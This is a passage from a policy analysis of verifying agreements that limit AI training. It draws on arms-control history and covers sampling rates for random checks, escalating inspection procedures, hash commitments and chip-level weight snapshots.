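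The CIA weighed the same trade-off in a 1951 report on disarmament, considering which side would gain more from the "collateral" information that inspections produced. The best-documented change in position came in the talks on intermediate-range missiles. In the first round (1980 to 1983), the United States proposed inspections anywhere at any time. The Soviet Union refused, and American officials eventually realised that they couldn't accept their own proposal either. In the second round (1985 to 1987), the Americans proposed continuous access to only one production site, with a sensor to show whether a missile leaving it was of the banned type. The banned SS-20 and the permitted SS-25 had the same first stage, and inspectors told them apart by measuring neutrons, according to Help Net Security's *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem* (2026). The two governments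 signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty in 1987.

The arms races in these cases account for about 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries. That shows how much was at stake, but not that the trade-off was decisive each time. The Iraqi evidence is the strongest because the recordings document the motive. The missile talks are harder to interpret because the inspection plan improved between the two rounds, but Soviet leaders also came to believe that their military opposed inspections mainly to hide waste and incompetence.

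Other writers give politics more weight. Panda (2026), in *Trust, but P(verify)*, regards political obstacles, domestic and international, as the main barrier to nuclear verification. Vaynman (2026), in *Enemies in Agreement*, argues that leadership changes and social unrest can make agreements possible. Coe and Vaynman reply that the trade-off is largely what makes domestic politics so difficult, because each government refuses the inspections that would satisfy the other's hardliners. This is plausible, but it makes the two explanations hard to separate in the historical record.

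### Why missiles were easier to check than biotechnology

*Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) examines 24 military technologies, considering how easily an outsider can distinguish each one's military uses from its civilian ones and how widely the armed forces and the economy use it. The ease of telling the uses apart determines how closely inspectors have to look, and the breadth of use determines how much else they will see.

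In the early 1960s, the Soviet Union used the same boosters and sites to launch satellites and test missiles. When the superpowers discussed a missile freeze in 1964, the United States wanted to inspect both missile and space facilities, and the talks failed. By the early 1970s, military missiles were in underground silos, while space rockets had become larger and flew from well-known launch centres. The United States stopped demanding inspections, and the two sides agreed on limits. Long-range rockets also had only a few uses, so inspections under later treaties revealed relatively little about other forces.

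Coe and Vaynman credit this success to better satellites. Vaynman and Volpe emphasise that the rockets themselves had become easier to tell apart, and cite a 1971 American intelligence estimate that relied on those physical differences. If they are right, states can make an agreement easier to verify by changing what they build as well as by improving their sensors. Scher and Thiergart's proposal to limit the connections between inference chips would do this for AI by making a permitted cluster look different from one that could train a large model.

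Biological weapons are harder to verify than missiles because the agents are microscopic and many industries use the same equipment. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans the weapons but has no standing inspectorate. Its members negotiated a verification protocol from 1995 until 2001, when the United States rejected the draft. In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) gives the example of a fermenter that can make beer, vaccines or a biological agent, in a plant full of unrelated commercial secrets. He attributes the protocol's failure partly to disputes over commercial confidentiality, defensive biological research and export controls. The dispute over export controls, unlike the other two, was not largely about disclosure, so the physical features of biotechnology explain only part of the failure.

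Civilian nuclear technology lies between these cases. Its plants can also support a bomb programme, so inspectors must look closely, but they learn little about a country's other forces. In 1967, West German officials worried that the Soviet Union would use international inspectors for industrial espionage. They were not worried about military secrets outside the nuclear programme, and West Germany eventually accepted inspections.

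Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to pose the same problems as biotechnology, but more severely. Outsiders would need access to a system's inner workings to tell military uses from civilian ones, and the same algorithms might be used throughout the economy and the armed forces. Vaynman and Volpe conclude that states should regulate how others use AI instead of what AI they possess, but admit that this lets states respond only after the harm has occurred.

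Their conclusion fits rules on military applications better than rules on the scale of training. Daley places large clusters, which are physical installations, somewhere between missile silos and biotechnology. Harack and colleagues are fairly hopeful about checking data-centre computation, but still expect detailed rules on AI-enabled weapons to remain politically very difficult.

### What the leader and the follower each lose

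Suppose two rival states agree that each may read the complete training record of one of the other's models. The leader's developer needed 7 × 10^25 operations to reach a certain level of capability, and the follower's needed three times as many, 2.1 × 10^26. By copying the leader's methods, the follower might save two-thirds of the computation on its next model. The leader would find few methods worth copying, so in this respect it would lose far more from the exchange than the follower would.

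The follower, by contrast, reveals its weaknesses. The leader learns that its own methods are three times as efficient as the follower's, and it may see which shortages or engineering problems are holding the follower back. It could use this information to time its own projects or to restrict exports of whatever the follower lacks. Disclosure would also expose a follower that had hoped to seem stronger than it was, putting it in Britain's position between the wars.

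Which side loses more also depends on the kind of data disclosed. Revealing training code usually hurts the leader more, because its code is better. Revealing chip counts and records of breakdowns may hurt the follower more, if it depends on a few vulnerable suppliers. A leader with plenty of chips might even publish its own count to discourage competition. Identical disclosure rules could therefore harm one state much more than the other.

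Inspectors also learn less that is new in a country where a free press already reports on companies and data centres. Where the government controls such information, the same visit may reveal much more, including weaknesses unrelated to AI. Coe and Vaynman found that the United States regarded its own openness as a disadvantage against the Soviet Union and so favoured inspections, which the Soviet Union resisted. What a visit reveals also depends on where each state does its sensitive work. Daley points out that a single cluster may serve commercial products, intelligence analysis and military programmes. If one state runs all three together and the other runs them separately, the first exposes more of its sensitive work when each side opens one data centre to inspectors.

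Negotiators can partly compensate a state that loses more from disclosure. They might give it access to chips, or let it disclose less of its most sensitive data in return for disclosing more of something else. In Coe and Vaynman's model, A does this by making more generous offers. But compensation can't help once disclosure has given the verifier so much information that it would rather exploit it than continue the deal.

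### When rivals know how close they are

Accurate information about progress can affect how two rivals behave, even if it reveals no methods. *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, models several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, and its safety level is the probability that its system causes no disaster. Teams also differ in enmity, which measures how much they mind a rival's safe victory. A team with an enmity of 1 considers losing as bad as a disaster.

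When two teams' capabilities are public, the leader can choose a safety level equal to its lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1. If it chose a higher level, the follower would cut its own safety and win. At an enmity of 1, a lead of 0.1 gives a safety level of 0.1, and therefore a 90% chance of disaster. A lead of 0.6 gives a 40% chance.

If neither team knows either capability, both choose a safety level based on the typical gap between them. If capabilities are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and enmity is 1, that level is 0.5. When capabilities are public, the average level falls to 0.33. This fits the paper's general finding that the danger grows as teams learn more about each other's capabilities and their own. But public capabilities make the race safer when the lead turns out to be larger than 0.5, which happens in a quarter of cases, and more dangerous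 in the rest.

*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) also compares cases where capabilities are unknown, private or public. In its model, better performance makes a competitor more likely, but not certain, to win, and the effect of information depends on the conditions of the race.

Neither model shows how much a verification system should reveal, because both describe a race with no agreement to enforce. The models measure a possible harm of information but leave out its main benefit, which is to make restraint possible. They do give a reason to keep progress out of verification results, especially between close rivals. A statement that a training run stayed below a limit reveals much less about the gap between rivals than a list of test scores would.

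### Better analysis helps the verifier and the spy

Daley accepts that satellites, remote sensors and automated analysis can replace some visits, which might ease the trade-off, but he argues that software able to find a forbidden training run can also be used to infer things that the data proving compliance were not meant to reveal. He considers an agreement under which the United States and China would declare large training runs in advance and allow monitoring of them. Regular summary reports could reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments, and records of available chips and breakdowns could reveal how reliable a country's computing is. Even a very narrow report might show when a new model is due if it were combined with information on power use, satellite images, job advertisements, publications and shipments.

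The hypothetical developer with the 10^26 limit, for example, was willing to reveal that it had used 20,000 H100 chips for 90 days, but wanted to hide its ratio of training data to model size. Suppose a rival learns from another source, perhaps by studying the finished model's speed and price, that the model has about 400 billion parameters. The rival also guesses that the developer trained in BF16 at 45% to 50% utilisation. With the disclosed number of chips and days, it can then calculate that the run used between 6.9 × 10^25 and 7.7 × 10^25 operations. Dividing by six times the number of parameters gives 29 to 32 trillion tokens, or 72 to 80 per parameter. This is close to the true figure of 75, and the rival did not need to see any of the training record.

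The inspected party also has to consider that a rival can store today's reports and examine them again with the software of 2030. Daley expects this to set off a cycle. The inspected party fears what others may infer, so it restricts the data, which makes the verifier less certain and leads it to ask for more. Domestic opponents of the agreement then use the uncertainty to demand a stricter standard, which requires still more access.

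He traces the last step to the test-ban talks of 1963. The Soviet Union offered three inspections a year and the United States wanted seven, since instruments could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake. Each number reflected how much doubt that government would tolerate, which science alone could not determine. The treaty signed that year left out underground tests.

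Daley proposes a requirement he calls filterability. Under it, the designers of a check should use both technical means and the institutions that handle the data to make the compliance claim separable from all other information. The inspected party should be able to confirm what the verifier collected, kept and passed on. Before anyone relies on a method, a technical body should test how much information it leaks when the verifier repeats its questions or combines the answers with other data. The sensor in the missile treaty roughly met this standard, because it identified the banned type without revealing the design of the permitted one. Daley admits that nobody has shown that monitoring of AI training can meet it against a hostile state.

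Daley's argument is persuasive about detailed data, but he doesn't measure whether detection or unwanted inference improves faster, and the answer may differ between kinds of report. One yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit of information, however good the analysis becomes. Five years of quarterly answers carry at most 20 bits, as long as their timing is fixed in advance. A rival could still use one of those bits to choose between two theories it already had. But power readings taken every second could carry far more information, so the danger he describes grows mostly with how much detail leaves the site.

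### Where the comparison with arms control fails

In Coe and Vaynman's model, an agreement can save both sides money because weapons cost money and bring only power in return. Training an AI model, however, can pay for itself. If a period of forbidden training earned B 0.3 instead of costing it 0.02, the required detection probability in the earlier example would rise from 0.19 to 0.54. It would probably rise further, because an agreement that gives up those earnings also saves the two sides less. Coe and Vaynman acknowledge that their model also leaves out losses to the civilian economy. For example, the interwar powers could have made limits on mechanised armies easy to check by banning all motor vehicles, but the model doesn't include the economic harm this would have caused. NIPP, an American defence-policy institute, makes a broader objection. It considers AI a general-purpose technology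 and doubts that arms control, which counts and caps weapons, suits an industrial competition over chips, factories, talent and energy.

The model also assumes that everyone learns immediately when B succeeds, because B wants to use its new strength in bargaining. A state with a powerful new AI model might prefer to use it quietly. It could then keep collecting its reward under the deal, and the verifier would lose one of its two ways of discovering the violation. In the example, the required detection probability without it rises to at least 0.24. The timing of detection also matters more, because, as Daley notes, it is too late to prevent anything if the verifier discovers a run only after the developer has finished and copied the model.

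Some nuclear agreements rested partly on parity, with each side able to destroy the other. A lasting lead in AI would remove that basis. If the leader expects its advantage to become permanent, it has little reason to accept a limit or even to warn its rival, however well the verification protects its secrets. The follower would want the agreement more, but would also have more to gain by cheating on it. Daley therefore limits his proposal to a world where neither side expects a small lead to last and both would give something up to avoid surprises. Nobody knows whether the present competition is like that. The dialogue and incident channel that the two governments agreed on in September 2026 don't depend on the answer, because they restrain neither side. War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) classes them as confidence-building measures,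 with no means of verification or enforcement.

Help Net Security adds that a model's weights and code give off no physical signal comparable to a missile's neutrons. This is a serious problem for rules about how a military model will behave, but a weaker objection to a limit on the size of training runs, because inspectors can measure the chips and electricity those runs use.

The comparison changes most when the competitor is a company. Panda complains that writers on AI often confuse the International Atomic Energy Agency's checks on civilian nuclear programmes inside a state with the checks that rival states make on each other's nuclear weapons. Coe and Vaynman's security condition concerns checks between rival states, where the verifier might exploit what it learns. A domestic regulator, which builds no competing models, is closer to the neutral third party that Coe and Vaynman suggest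 as a way around the trade-off. Such a monitor works only if both sides trust it to report violations and keep secrets.

An agreement between states would also divide gains and losses differently from a nuclear treaty. A government that opens its missile bases risks its own secrets in return for assurance, but when it opens a company's data centre for the same assurance, the company bears much of the loss. The government and the company may disagree about what counts as a loss. If an inspection exposed one American developer's methods to another, the United States might be no weaker, but the first company could lose the advantage its business depends on.

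## How many records to check, and what to ask for when a check fails

A developer loses less from disclosure if the verifier examines fewer of its records. How few will do depends on who might cheat. The idea of a covert adversary comes from cryptography. Aumann and Lindell, in *Security Against Covert Adversaries* (2007), introduced it to describe companies and institutions that would cheat if they could but can't afford the embarrassment and loss of reputation that follow discovery. Such a party weighs the risk against the benefit, so the verifier doesn't have to catch it every time. Cankaya gives the condition under which cheating stops being worthwhile:

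detection probability × cost of getting caught > expected gain

If a forbidden training run is worth $1 billion to a company, and getting caught would cost it $10 billion in fines and lost business, any detection probability above 10% deters it. A state that cheats on a treaty risks retaliation and the collapse of the agreement, which are much harder to value in dollars.

### Why a small sample can be enough

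Suppose a developer has stored its training as a long series of records and has committed to them, so that it can no longer change them. The verifier then picks n records at random. If a fraction f of the records hides a violation, each pick misses with probability 1 − f, and all of them miss with probability (1 − f)^n. The detection probability is therefore:

1 − (1 − f)^n

If 1% of the records contain violations, 300 random checks have a 1 − 0.99^300, or about 95%, chance of finding at least one. The total number of records hardly affects this chance. The hypothetical run with the 10^26 limit consisted of about 1.9 million updates, and 300 is less than 0.02% of them.

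| Share of records that hide a violation | Checks for a 10% chance of detection | Checks for 50% | Checks for 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 | 7 | 29 |
| 1% | 11 | 69 | 299 |
| 0.1% | 106 | 693 | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 1,054 | 6,932 | 29,956 |

Eleven checks would be enough for the company with $10 billion to lose if a violation had to affect 1% of its records. Heavier penalties can therefore replace some disclosure, at least under domestic law, where a government can set the penalty. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) proposes similar sampling for customers who pay a company to fine-tune a model. If 100 of 1,000 blocks of work are false, a customer who checks 10 blocks has a 65% chance of finding a false one.

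The share f depends on the rule. A run that breaks a compute limit occupies many chips for a long time and leaves traces throughout the records, while banned text can fit into a few places. If the developer in the example put 3 billion tokens of cyberattack code into 190 of its updates, f would be 0.01%, and 300 checks would find the code only about 3% of the time. Baker and colleagues describe a similar problem called "glue-ing", in which a developer presents segments of different runs as one continuous run. Only the joins are false, so a random sample would probably miss them. They suggest running automated tests that need little compute on every segment and using random sampling for the checks that need more.

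A verifier can also choose to check the records where it expects problems. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) proposes audits of whether a laboratory's staff understand research that AI has done for them. If a quarter of the work would fail an audit, 17 audits have a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. When failures are rarer, auditors have to rely more on warning signs, though under the proposal they would still choose some audits at random. Targeting raises the chance of detection, but it also lets the verifier choose what it sees, and a rival state might choose the records that interest its own engineers.

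### How many chips to inspect

Shavit applies the same reasoning to chips. In his scheme, each chip saves a fingerprint of the weights in its memory at random moments, on average once every ten days. One fingerprint from a forbidden training run is enough to expose the run, so inspectors need to find only one chip that took part.

A training run of 1.27 × 10^26 operations would take about 49,000 H100 chips to complete in 30 days, if they worked constantly at 10^15 operations a second, as Shavit assumes. If the developer owns 100,000 chips, a randomly chosen chip took part with probability 0.49. A chip that took part has a 1 − e^(−0.1 × 30), or 0.95, chance of having saved at least one snapshot in that time. Each inspection therefore succeeds 47% of the time, and four inspections a month catch the run with a probability of about 92%. Shavit is slightly more cautious, giving 60 chips a year,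 or five a month, for a 90% chance.

The number of inspections needed rises in proportion to the stock of chips and falls as the forbidden run gets larger. Among 10 million chips, catching the same run requires 6,020 inspections a year. To catch a run the size of GPT-3's (3.14 × 10^23 operations) among 100,000 chips, inspectors would need to check about 24,300 chips a year, nearly a quarter of the stock.

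These figures are guaranteed to be enough only for runs that reach twice the limit. A snapshot from before the limit doesn't prove a breach, because the developer could have stopped there, so inspectors need a second stretch of training, as long as the first, to catch one. To catch smaller breaches, a verifier can calculate with half the limit and inspect about twice as many chips. The figures also assume that there is a complete register of who owns which chips and that inspectors would notice tampering with a chip's log.

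Shavit checked two ways a developer could try to evade the sampling. It could use fewer chips for longer, but then the verifier samples each chip in more months, and the detection probability falls by less than 5%. Or it could spread the work over more chips for less time each, but this makes detection more likely because the same number of snapshots ends up on more chips.

When states verify each other's training, a government could make several companies each contribute a few chips to one secret run. To catch this, Shavit would treat all the world's chips as a single pool. He estimates that catching a run of 10^25 operations among 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, would take 232,000 inspections a year. At 1,000 inspections per person, that would require 232 inspectors, compared with the International Atomic Energy Agency's 280 in 2021.

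The inspections themselves reveal little, but the developer must produce a training record for every snapshot the inspectors find, even one from a small experiment far below the limit. This is because one chip holds only a fragment of a model, and nobody can tell from a fragment how large the whole run was.

### Honest developers fail checks too

Aumann and Lindell require that a protocol accuse a party only if it cheated, and Coe and Vaynman assume the same of the signal in their model. Checks on AI training can't meet this standard, because an honest developer can fail them. Repeating a calculation may give a slightly different result because the chips added numbers in another order, or an engineer may have filed the wrong settings by mistake. *SciCheck* (2026), a framework for testing whether researchers trained a model as they had specified, therefore defines one error rate for rejecting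 honest work and another for accepting dishonest work. A stricter check accepts less dishonest work but rejects more honest work.

Even a low rate of false alarms adds up over many checks. If an honest record fails 0.1% of the time, an honest developer who faces 300 checks in a month has a 26% chance of at least one failure (1 − 0.999^300). Over a year of 3,600 checks, the chance is about 97%.

The probability that a failed check indicates cheating depends on how common cheating is. Suppose that 1% of developers cheat in a given month, each hiding violations in 1% of its records. Of 10,000 monthly reviews, 100 would then involve cheating developers, and about 95 of these would find a failure. The other 9,900 would involve honest developers, and about 2,570 of these would also find one. Only about 3.6% of the reviews that found a failure would therefore involve a cheating developer. A verifier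 that treated every failure as a violation would accuse about 27 honest developers for each dishonest one.

The assumed false-positive rate of 0.1% is, if anything, optimistic. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) tests a check that compares the electric current entering a chip with the work its owner has declared, and reports false-positive rates of 0.1% on idle chips and 0.6% on chips generating text. At 0.6%, an honest developer would fail at least one of 300 checks in 84% of months. At the 1% that Kimpson and colleagues chose for their power-based detector, that rises to 95% of months, as often as the cheat in the first example. The researchers could set the alarm threshold from simulated data. A real verifier would need either power readings known to contain no training, which would require some disclosure before the checks begin, or artificial readings generated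 from what it observed.

The verifier does better to respond to every failure than to ignore isolated ones, provided that its first response places almost no burden on an honest developer. In the example, an honest developer averages 0.3 failures a month and a cheat about 3.3. If the verifier acted only on three or more failures a month, about 64% of its suspicions would be correct, but it would catch only about 64% of the cheats instead of 95%. A cheat could reduce its chance of being caught further by hiding less.

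### A series of larger disclosures

Cankaya argues that both sides should test the system beforehand to learn what typically causes false alarms, then agree on a procedure for disclosing progressively more information when a check fails. The procedure has to end by attributing the failure to either technical error or malice. Otherwise, a cheat can dismiss every anomaly as a malfunction, and a suspicious verifier can treat every malfunction as a breach of the treaty. He cites the American misjudgment of Iraq's weapons as an example of the second danger.

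He doesn't specify what an investigation would involve, but Baker and colleagues suggest several possible steps. A verifier with ambiguous findings could request clarification, investigate one facility or activity more intensively, ask for more intrusive access, or demand a temporary shutdown. The table arranges most of these steps into an example sequence, with illustrative numbers and deadlines.

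| Step and deadline | What the inspected party discloses | When the matter ends |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Rerun the failed record on other machines (2 days) | More pass-or-fail results | The reruns pass, and both sides log a technical fault |
| 2. Request an explanation (7 days) | The cause, with any corrected setting or file | The corrected record passes |
| 3. Check 3,000 more records (7 days) | The number that fail even when rerun | No more than five do |
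| 4. Examine the failures in detail (14 days) | Whether data, code or weights failed to match, then the relevant code | Engineers from both sides agree on a technical cause |
| 5. Inspect the site (30 days) | Chips, logs and seals; answers from staff | Inspectors attribute the failure to a fault or a violation |

The first step does most to protect honest developers. Suppose reruns clear 95% of honest failures and no real violations. An honest developer then has a 1.5% chance of reaching step 2 in a given month, instead of 26%, and about 39% of the cases that get there involve cheating. This requires the developer to disclose only a few more passes or failures.

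The third step is much more informative, because an honest developer would expect almost none of the 3,000 records to fail twice, while the cheat in the example would expect about 30. This assumes that faults are independent. One software bug could corrupt hundreds of records, so even a large number of failures doesn't prove guilt, and someone has to find the cause at step 4. The stopping rule also lets small violations through. A developer that hid its violation in 0.1% of the records would typically have three failures at step 3 and escape. This may be acceptable for a compute limit, but for a ban on dangerous data the parties would need a lower failure threshold or a search of all the data.

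Some failures call for skipping the first step. Cankaya separates three cases. If a record is missing or doesn't match its commitment, the developer has failed outright, and a rerun will not help. If repeating the calculation gives a different result, the cause may be a false declaration or a technical problem. In the third case, each side examines the record on its own computer, and the two outputs don't match. Neither computer then releases a result, and the mismatch should be investigated, with the verifier's equipment as suspect as the developer's records.

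The developer begins to reveal its methods in step 4. Baker and colleagues suggest that tests gradually release more information to more people, starting with the developer's own most relevant employees. The verifier would read code directly only as a last resort, since this gives up confidentiality. For step 5, Scher and Thiergart note that physical access to data centres can often substitute for technical methods that don't yet work. If a developer does not want foreign inspectors in the data centre, Shavit would allow it to send the selected chips to a neutral site with their storage removed.

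Agreeing on the series in advance also makes a refusal stronger evidence of a violation. A party that refuses a narrow step can't easily claim to be protecting its secrets, because it has already judged that disclosure acceptable. Shavit therefore treats refusal as an indication of guilt, as in a financial audit. Baker and colleagues suggest that an agreement could define refusal as a violation of procedure, so that the verifier wouldn't have to prove what the party was hiding.

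The whole series takes up to 60 days, and the run in the example lasted 90, so a violation that the verifier first notices in the second month could be complete before the inspectors report. In extreme cases, Baker and colleagues would let a verifier demand that the developer switch off some or all of its clusters during the investigation. At $2 per chip-hour, a price they use in another calculation, a week without the example's 20,000 chips would cost about $6.7 million. That would be absurd after a first failed check, which nearly always has an innocent cause, but may be reasonable after step 3. The same applies to their proposal to impose part of a penalty while the evidence is still inconclusive.

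A domestic regulator can shorten the series of demands because it can read the failing records itself under a duty of confidentiality, and a court can settle a dispute over what it may demand next. Rival states have neither option, so they need to negotiate the steps, deadlines and consequences before the first check fails.

### Test bans, chemical weapons and North Korea

The sampling formula supports Daley's view in War on the Rocks that the 1963 dispute over whether to allow three or seven test-ban inspections a year was political. If instruments had recorded 50 tremors a year that might have been explosions, and five were secret tests, three random inspections would have had a 28% chance of finding at least one test, and seven would have had a 55% chance. Either number could deter a state that had enough to lose, though neither guaranteed detection. In practice, inspectors would have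 visited the most suspicious tremors first, which would have improved the odds in both cases.

Adding an annual quota of this kind to the series would limit how much the verifier can learn, but a developer can easily make its own records fail, unlike a state, which cannot make earthquakes. The developer could use up the year's inspections on harmless faults in January and start a forbidden run in February. A quota on AI inspections would therefore have to leave out failures that the developer caused, or allow extra inspections after an unusual number of faults.

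The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, sets no quota on challenge inspections. Any member can request one at any site in another member's territory, and the accused state has no right to refuse. To prevent abuse, the Convention's Executive Council can stop an inspection within 12 hours if three-quarters of its members find the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the treaty. It can also consider whether a state that abused the procedure should pay for the inspection. Inspectors have 84 hours on site unless the inspected state agrees to more.

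During those hours the inspected state may use managed access to protect secrets unrelated to chemical weapons. It can remove sensitive papers, cover equipment, log off computers, and limit chemical analysis to whether listed substances are present. It can also have inspectors choose at random which rooms to enter. If it withholds full access, it must make every reasonable effort to show by other means that what it hid has nothing to do with the accusation. Daley's proposed agreement on AI training would also use managed access after evidence of non-compliance. In a data centre, the parties might cover equipment unrelated to the failed record and limit tests of the code to answering one question.

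These rules look well suited to step 5, but they are largely untested because no member requested a challenge inspection in the Convention's first 25 years. One likely reason is that a government has to accuse another publicly and may then find nothing. A series that starts automatically after a failed check avoids this problem because nobody has to make an accusation.

In North Korea, inspectors did begin with a technical discrepancy. The country declared in 1992 that it had separated a small amount of plutonium once, but the IAEA's analysis of samples suggested that it had done so several times. In February 1993, the agency requested a special inspection of two undeclared sites near the Yongbyon nuclear complex that it suspected of holding waste from the separation. North Korea called them military sites and refused. In March it announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty,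 and in April the agency's board found it in non-compliance and referred the case to the UN Security Council.

The small sample revealed a false declaration that North Korea had apparently not expected anyone to detect. The refusal also counted against North Korea, much as Shavit, and Baker and colleagues, would want. But the inspectors never saw the two sites, so they could not establish how much plutonium the country had. The Security Council only called on North Korea to reconsider. A 1994 agreement with the United States froze the main facilities and postponed the full accounting for years, but it collapsed before the accounting took place. The IAEA had a legal right to its last step but could not enforce it. Under Daley's proposal, the parties agree in advance what counts as a significant breach and what the consequences will be. That would have addressed part of the problem, though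 a state could still prefer the consequences to the inspection.

### Invented doubts and convenient faults

Each step of the series reveals more than the last, so an inspected party may fear that the verifier will invent doubts to obtain secrets, such as a rival's code. If records are selected at random and neither side controls the draw, the verifier may still be able to force an investigation, but it can't choose which record is investigated. The parties can also limit each step to the records that failed and those produced at the same time.

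Evidence that outsiders can check would also help. *Calling Out Cheaters* extends Aumann and Lindell's model so that a party which detects cheating receives a certificate it can publish. Third parties can check the certificate without seeing the honest party's data, and a malicious party cannot forge one to frame an innocent party. The method applies to joint calculations between two parties, and nobody has shown that it works for a whole training run. The principle applies best to a record that doesn't match its commitment, because any third party could confirm the mismatch. It helps much less with a tip from a spy or a suspicious satellite image, because a government may be unwilling to reveal the source of its doubts. Shavit suggests that verifiers keep some of their tests secret, as the IAEA does, which makes the tests harder to evade but leaves a developer that fails one unable to tell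 whether the failure is real. A sensible compromise would be to let tips, images and secret tests trigger only the first three steps, which reveal little, and to require a failure that both sides can see before the verifier reads any code.

The verifier's equipment, which handles secret data during a check, might also cause a fault deliberately to send a message. Cankaya warns that each deliberate fault can leak one bit. If the verifier sees which of 300 checks failed, a single fault could leak about eight bits, enough to identify one check out of 300. Running step 1 automatically and releasing only a monthly total would prevent most of this leakage. Cankaya proposes agreeing in advance on how many faults to allow before treating them as suspicious.

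A fault budget also limits the opposite abuse, in which the inspected party blames every failed check on its machines. If half of these excuses succeed, a 95% chance of detection falls to about 48%, and deterrence requires the loss from getting caught to be about twice the gain from cheating instead of roughly equal to it. In the example, an honest developer averages 3.6 failed checks a year before reruns, so it would exceed a budget of eight in about one year in 85. A developer with violations in 1% of its records would typically exceed the budget in the third month. One with violations in only 0.1% would exceed it in about 30% of years, so the budget still allows some patient, small-scale cheating.

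Some excuses, such as random memory errors, are easy to test. Baker and colleagues cite two older studies that found one to thirty such errors per billion hours of a device's operation. At the higher rate, the example's 43.2 million chip-hours would produce about one error, or some dozens if each chip contains many memory devices, which is far too few to explain failures in 0.1% of 1.9 million updates. Random errors also disappear when someone repeats the calculation, so they cannot explain a failure that remains after step 1. A fault in software or record-keeping remains after step 1, but the developer's engineers can usually reproduce it and show the verifier how it arose. The case is hardest when a developer plants a genuine bug to corrupt the records of a forbidden run. The developer could then give a true explanation at step 2 and still be cheating, so the verifier should accept the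 explanation only if the developer can also restore the damaged records or account for the chips' work in some other way.

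## Checking sealed records inside the developer's own data centre

Random checks are of little use if the developer can change a record after learning that the verifier has chosen it. The verifier could prevent this by copying every record in advance, but it would then hold the weights, code and data that the developer most wants to protect. Designers of verification systems have therefore looked for ways to detect any later change while leaving the records with the developer.

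### Fixing a record without showing it

These designs rely on hash functions, which turn a file of any size into a short string of fixed length. SHA-256, a widely used hash function, turns the word "hello" into 64 characters that begin 2cf24dba, and "Hello" into 64 that begin 185f8db3. Anyone who has the word can recompute its string instantly. Nobody knows a practical way to find a second file with the same string, or to recover a file from its string except by guessing.

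Suppose a developer hashes the line "learning rate = 0.0003" and sends the result, called a commitment, to the verifier. If the developer later claims the rate was 0.0001, the verifier hashes that line, gets a different string and knows the claim is false. But the verifier could cheat by hashing every plausible learning rate until one matched, which would reveal the real rate. To prevent this, the developer adds a long random number to the line before hashing it, and keeps the number secret until it opens the commitment by revealing the line.

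A developer can seal the records of a whole training run with one string. In the example with the 10^26 limit, the developer would hash each of its 1.9 million updates, then keep hashing the results in pairs until one string remained. Cryptographers call this structure a Merkle tree. To open one record, the developer supplies that record and 21 intermediate hashes, and the other records stay sealed.

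The developer has to commit before the verifier issues its random challenge. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 stored stretches of training broke the rule, and the verifier asks for 20 of the 1,000. A developer that learns which 20 before committing needs to forge only about two stretches. A developer that has already committed must either have forged all 100 well enough to pass or hope that the verifier draws none of them, which happens about 12% of the time.

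Commitments can also keep either side from controlling the draw. The developer commits to a secret number, the verifier announces its own, and the developer then reveals the secret number. The sum of the two, wrapping from 1,000 back to 1 as needed, determines which record is drawn.

A commitment fixes a record's contents, but a developer can commit to an invented record as easily as to a real one. The verifier therefore also needs evidence that connects the record to what the chips did.

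### Weight snapshots and retraining

Under Shavit's scheme, this evidence would come from snapshots of the weights that chips take at random times. Firmware, the basic software built into a chip, copies the weights to the developer's storage. It either keeps their hash in memory that nothing else can write to, or signs the hash and sends it to a server that the verifier trusts. The timing has to be random because a developer that knew the schedule could load harmless weights just before each snapshot.

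Even the fragment of a model on one chip contains millions of numbers or more, so two different training runs are extremely unlikely to produce the same fragment. To check the training record the developer has committed to for a snapshot, the verifier picks pairs of neighbouring checkpoints, W₁ and W₂, and has a computer repeat the recorded updates from W₁. The stretch of training between the two checkpoints passes if the resulting weights, W₂′, are within a small tolerance ε of W₂ (‖W₂ − W₂′‖ < ε).

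The spacing of the checkpoints largely determines how much storage and computation the check needs. A checkpoint of the example's 400-billion-parameter model takes up about 4.8 terabytes, assuming 12 bytes per weight, which includes the running averages that training software keeps. The table shows the resulting archive size and the computation needed to repeat 300 stretches.

| Updates between checkpoints | Size of the archive | Computation for 300 checks |
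|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 9 petabytes | 16% of the original run |
| 100 | 91 petabytes | 1.6% |
| 1 | 9,100 petabytes | 0.016% |

Shavit thinks developers would accept a 1% overhead much more readily than a 20% overhead. To limit the overhead to 1%, the developer in the example would have to save at least every hundred updates or so, and keep an archive of roughly 100,000 terabytes until the verifier had finished with it.

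A dishonest developer might also invent a second training record that leads to the same weights. In the crudest version, it claims that a snapshot shows the model's random starting weights, before any training. Shavit would block this by requiring developers to generate the starting weights from a short number, using a public method that a verifier can repeat. He would also have them commit to their data and settings before training begins, when they cannot yet know which weights the chips will record. Committing to data in advance is hard in reinforcement learning, where much of the data comes from the model's own attempts at a task. Other researchers had already defeated earlier tests of this type, and Shavit leaves a secure version as an open problem.

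Under this design, the verifier receives hashes of the snapshots and training records, and later a pass or fail. The developer keeps the weights, data and code, and loads them into a "trusted cluster" with no network connection, where they are checked. Both sides have to trust that cluster. The verifier also has to trust the firmware, although Shavit concedes that a chipmaker could conspire with a developer to add a way to disable it. Shavit proposed the design but did not build it.

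### Testing what a model remembers

Retraining takes too much compute to apply to every stretch of a run. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, looked for a test that needs less compute and could cover the whole run. They call the goal "proof of training data", meaning a procedure that convinces a verifier that particular data produced a set of weights.

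Their test uses the fact that a language model briefly remembers what it has just read. For a passage d and a checkpoint W, they define memorisation as

M(d, W) = average error on unseen text − error on d

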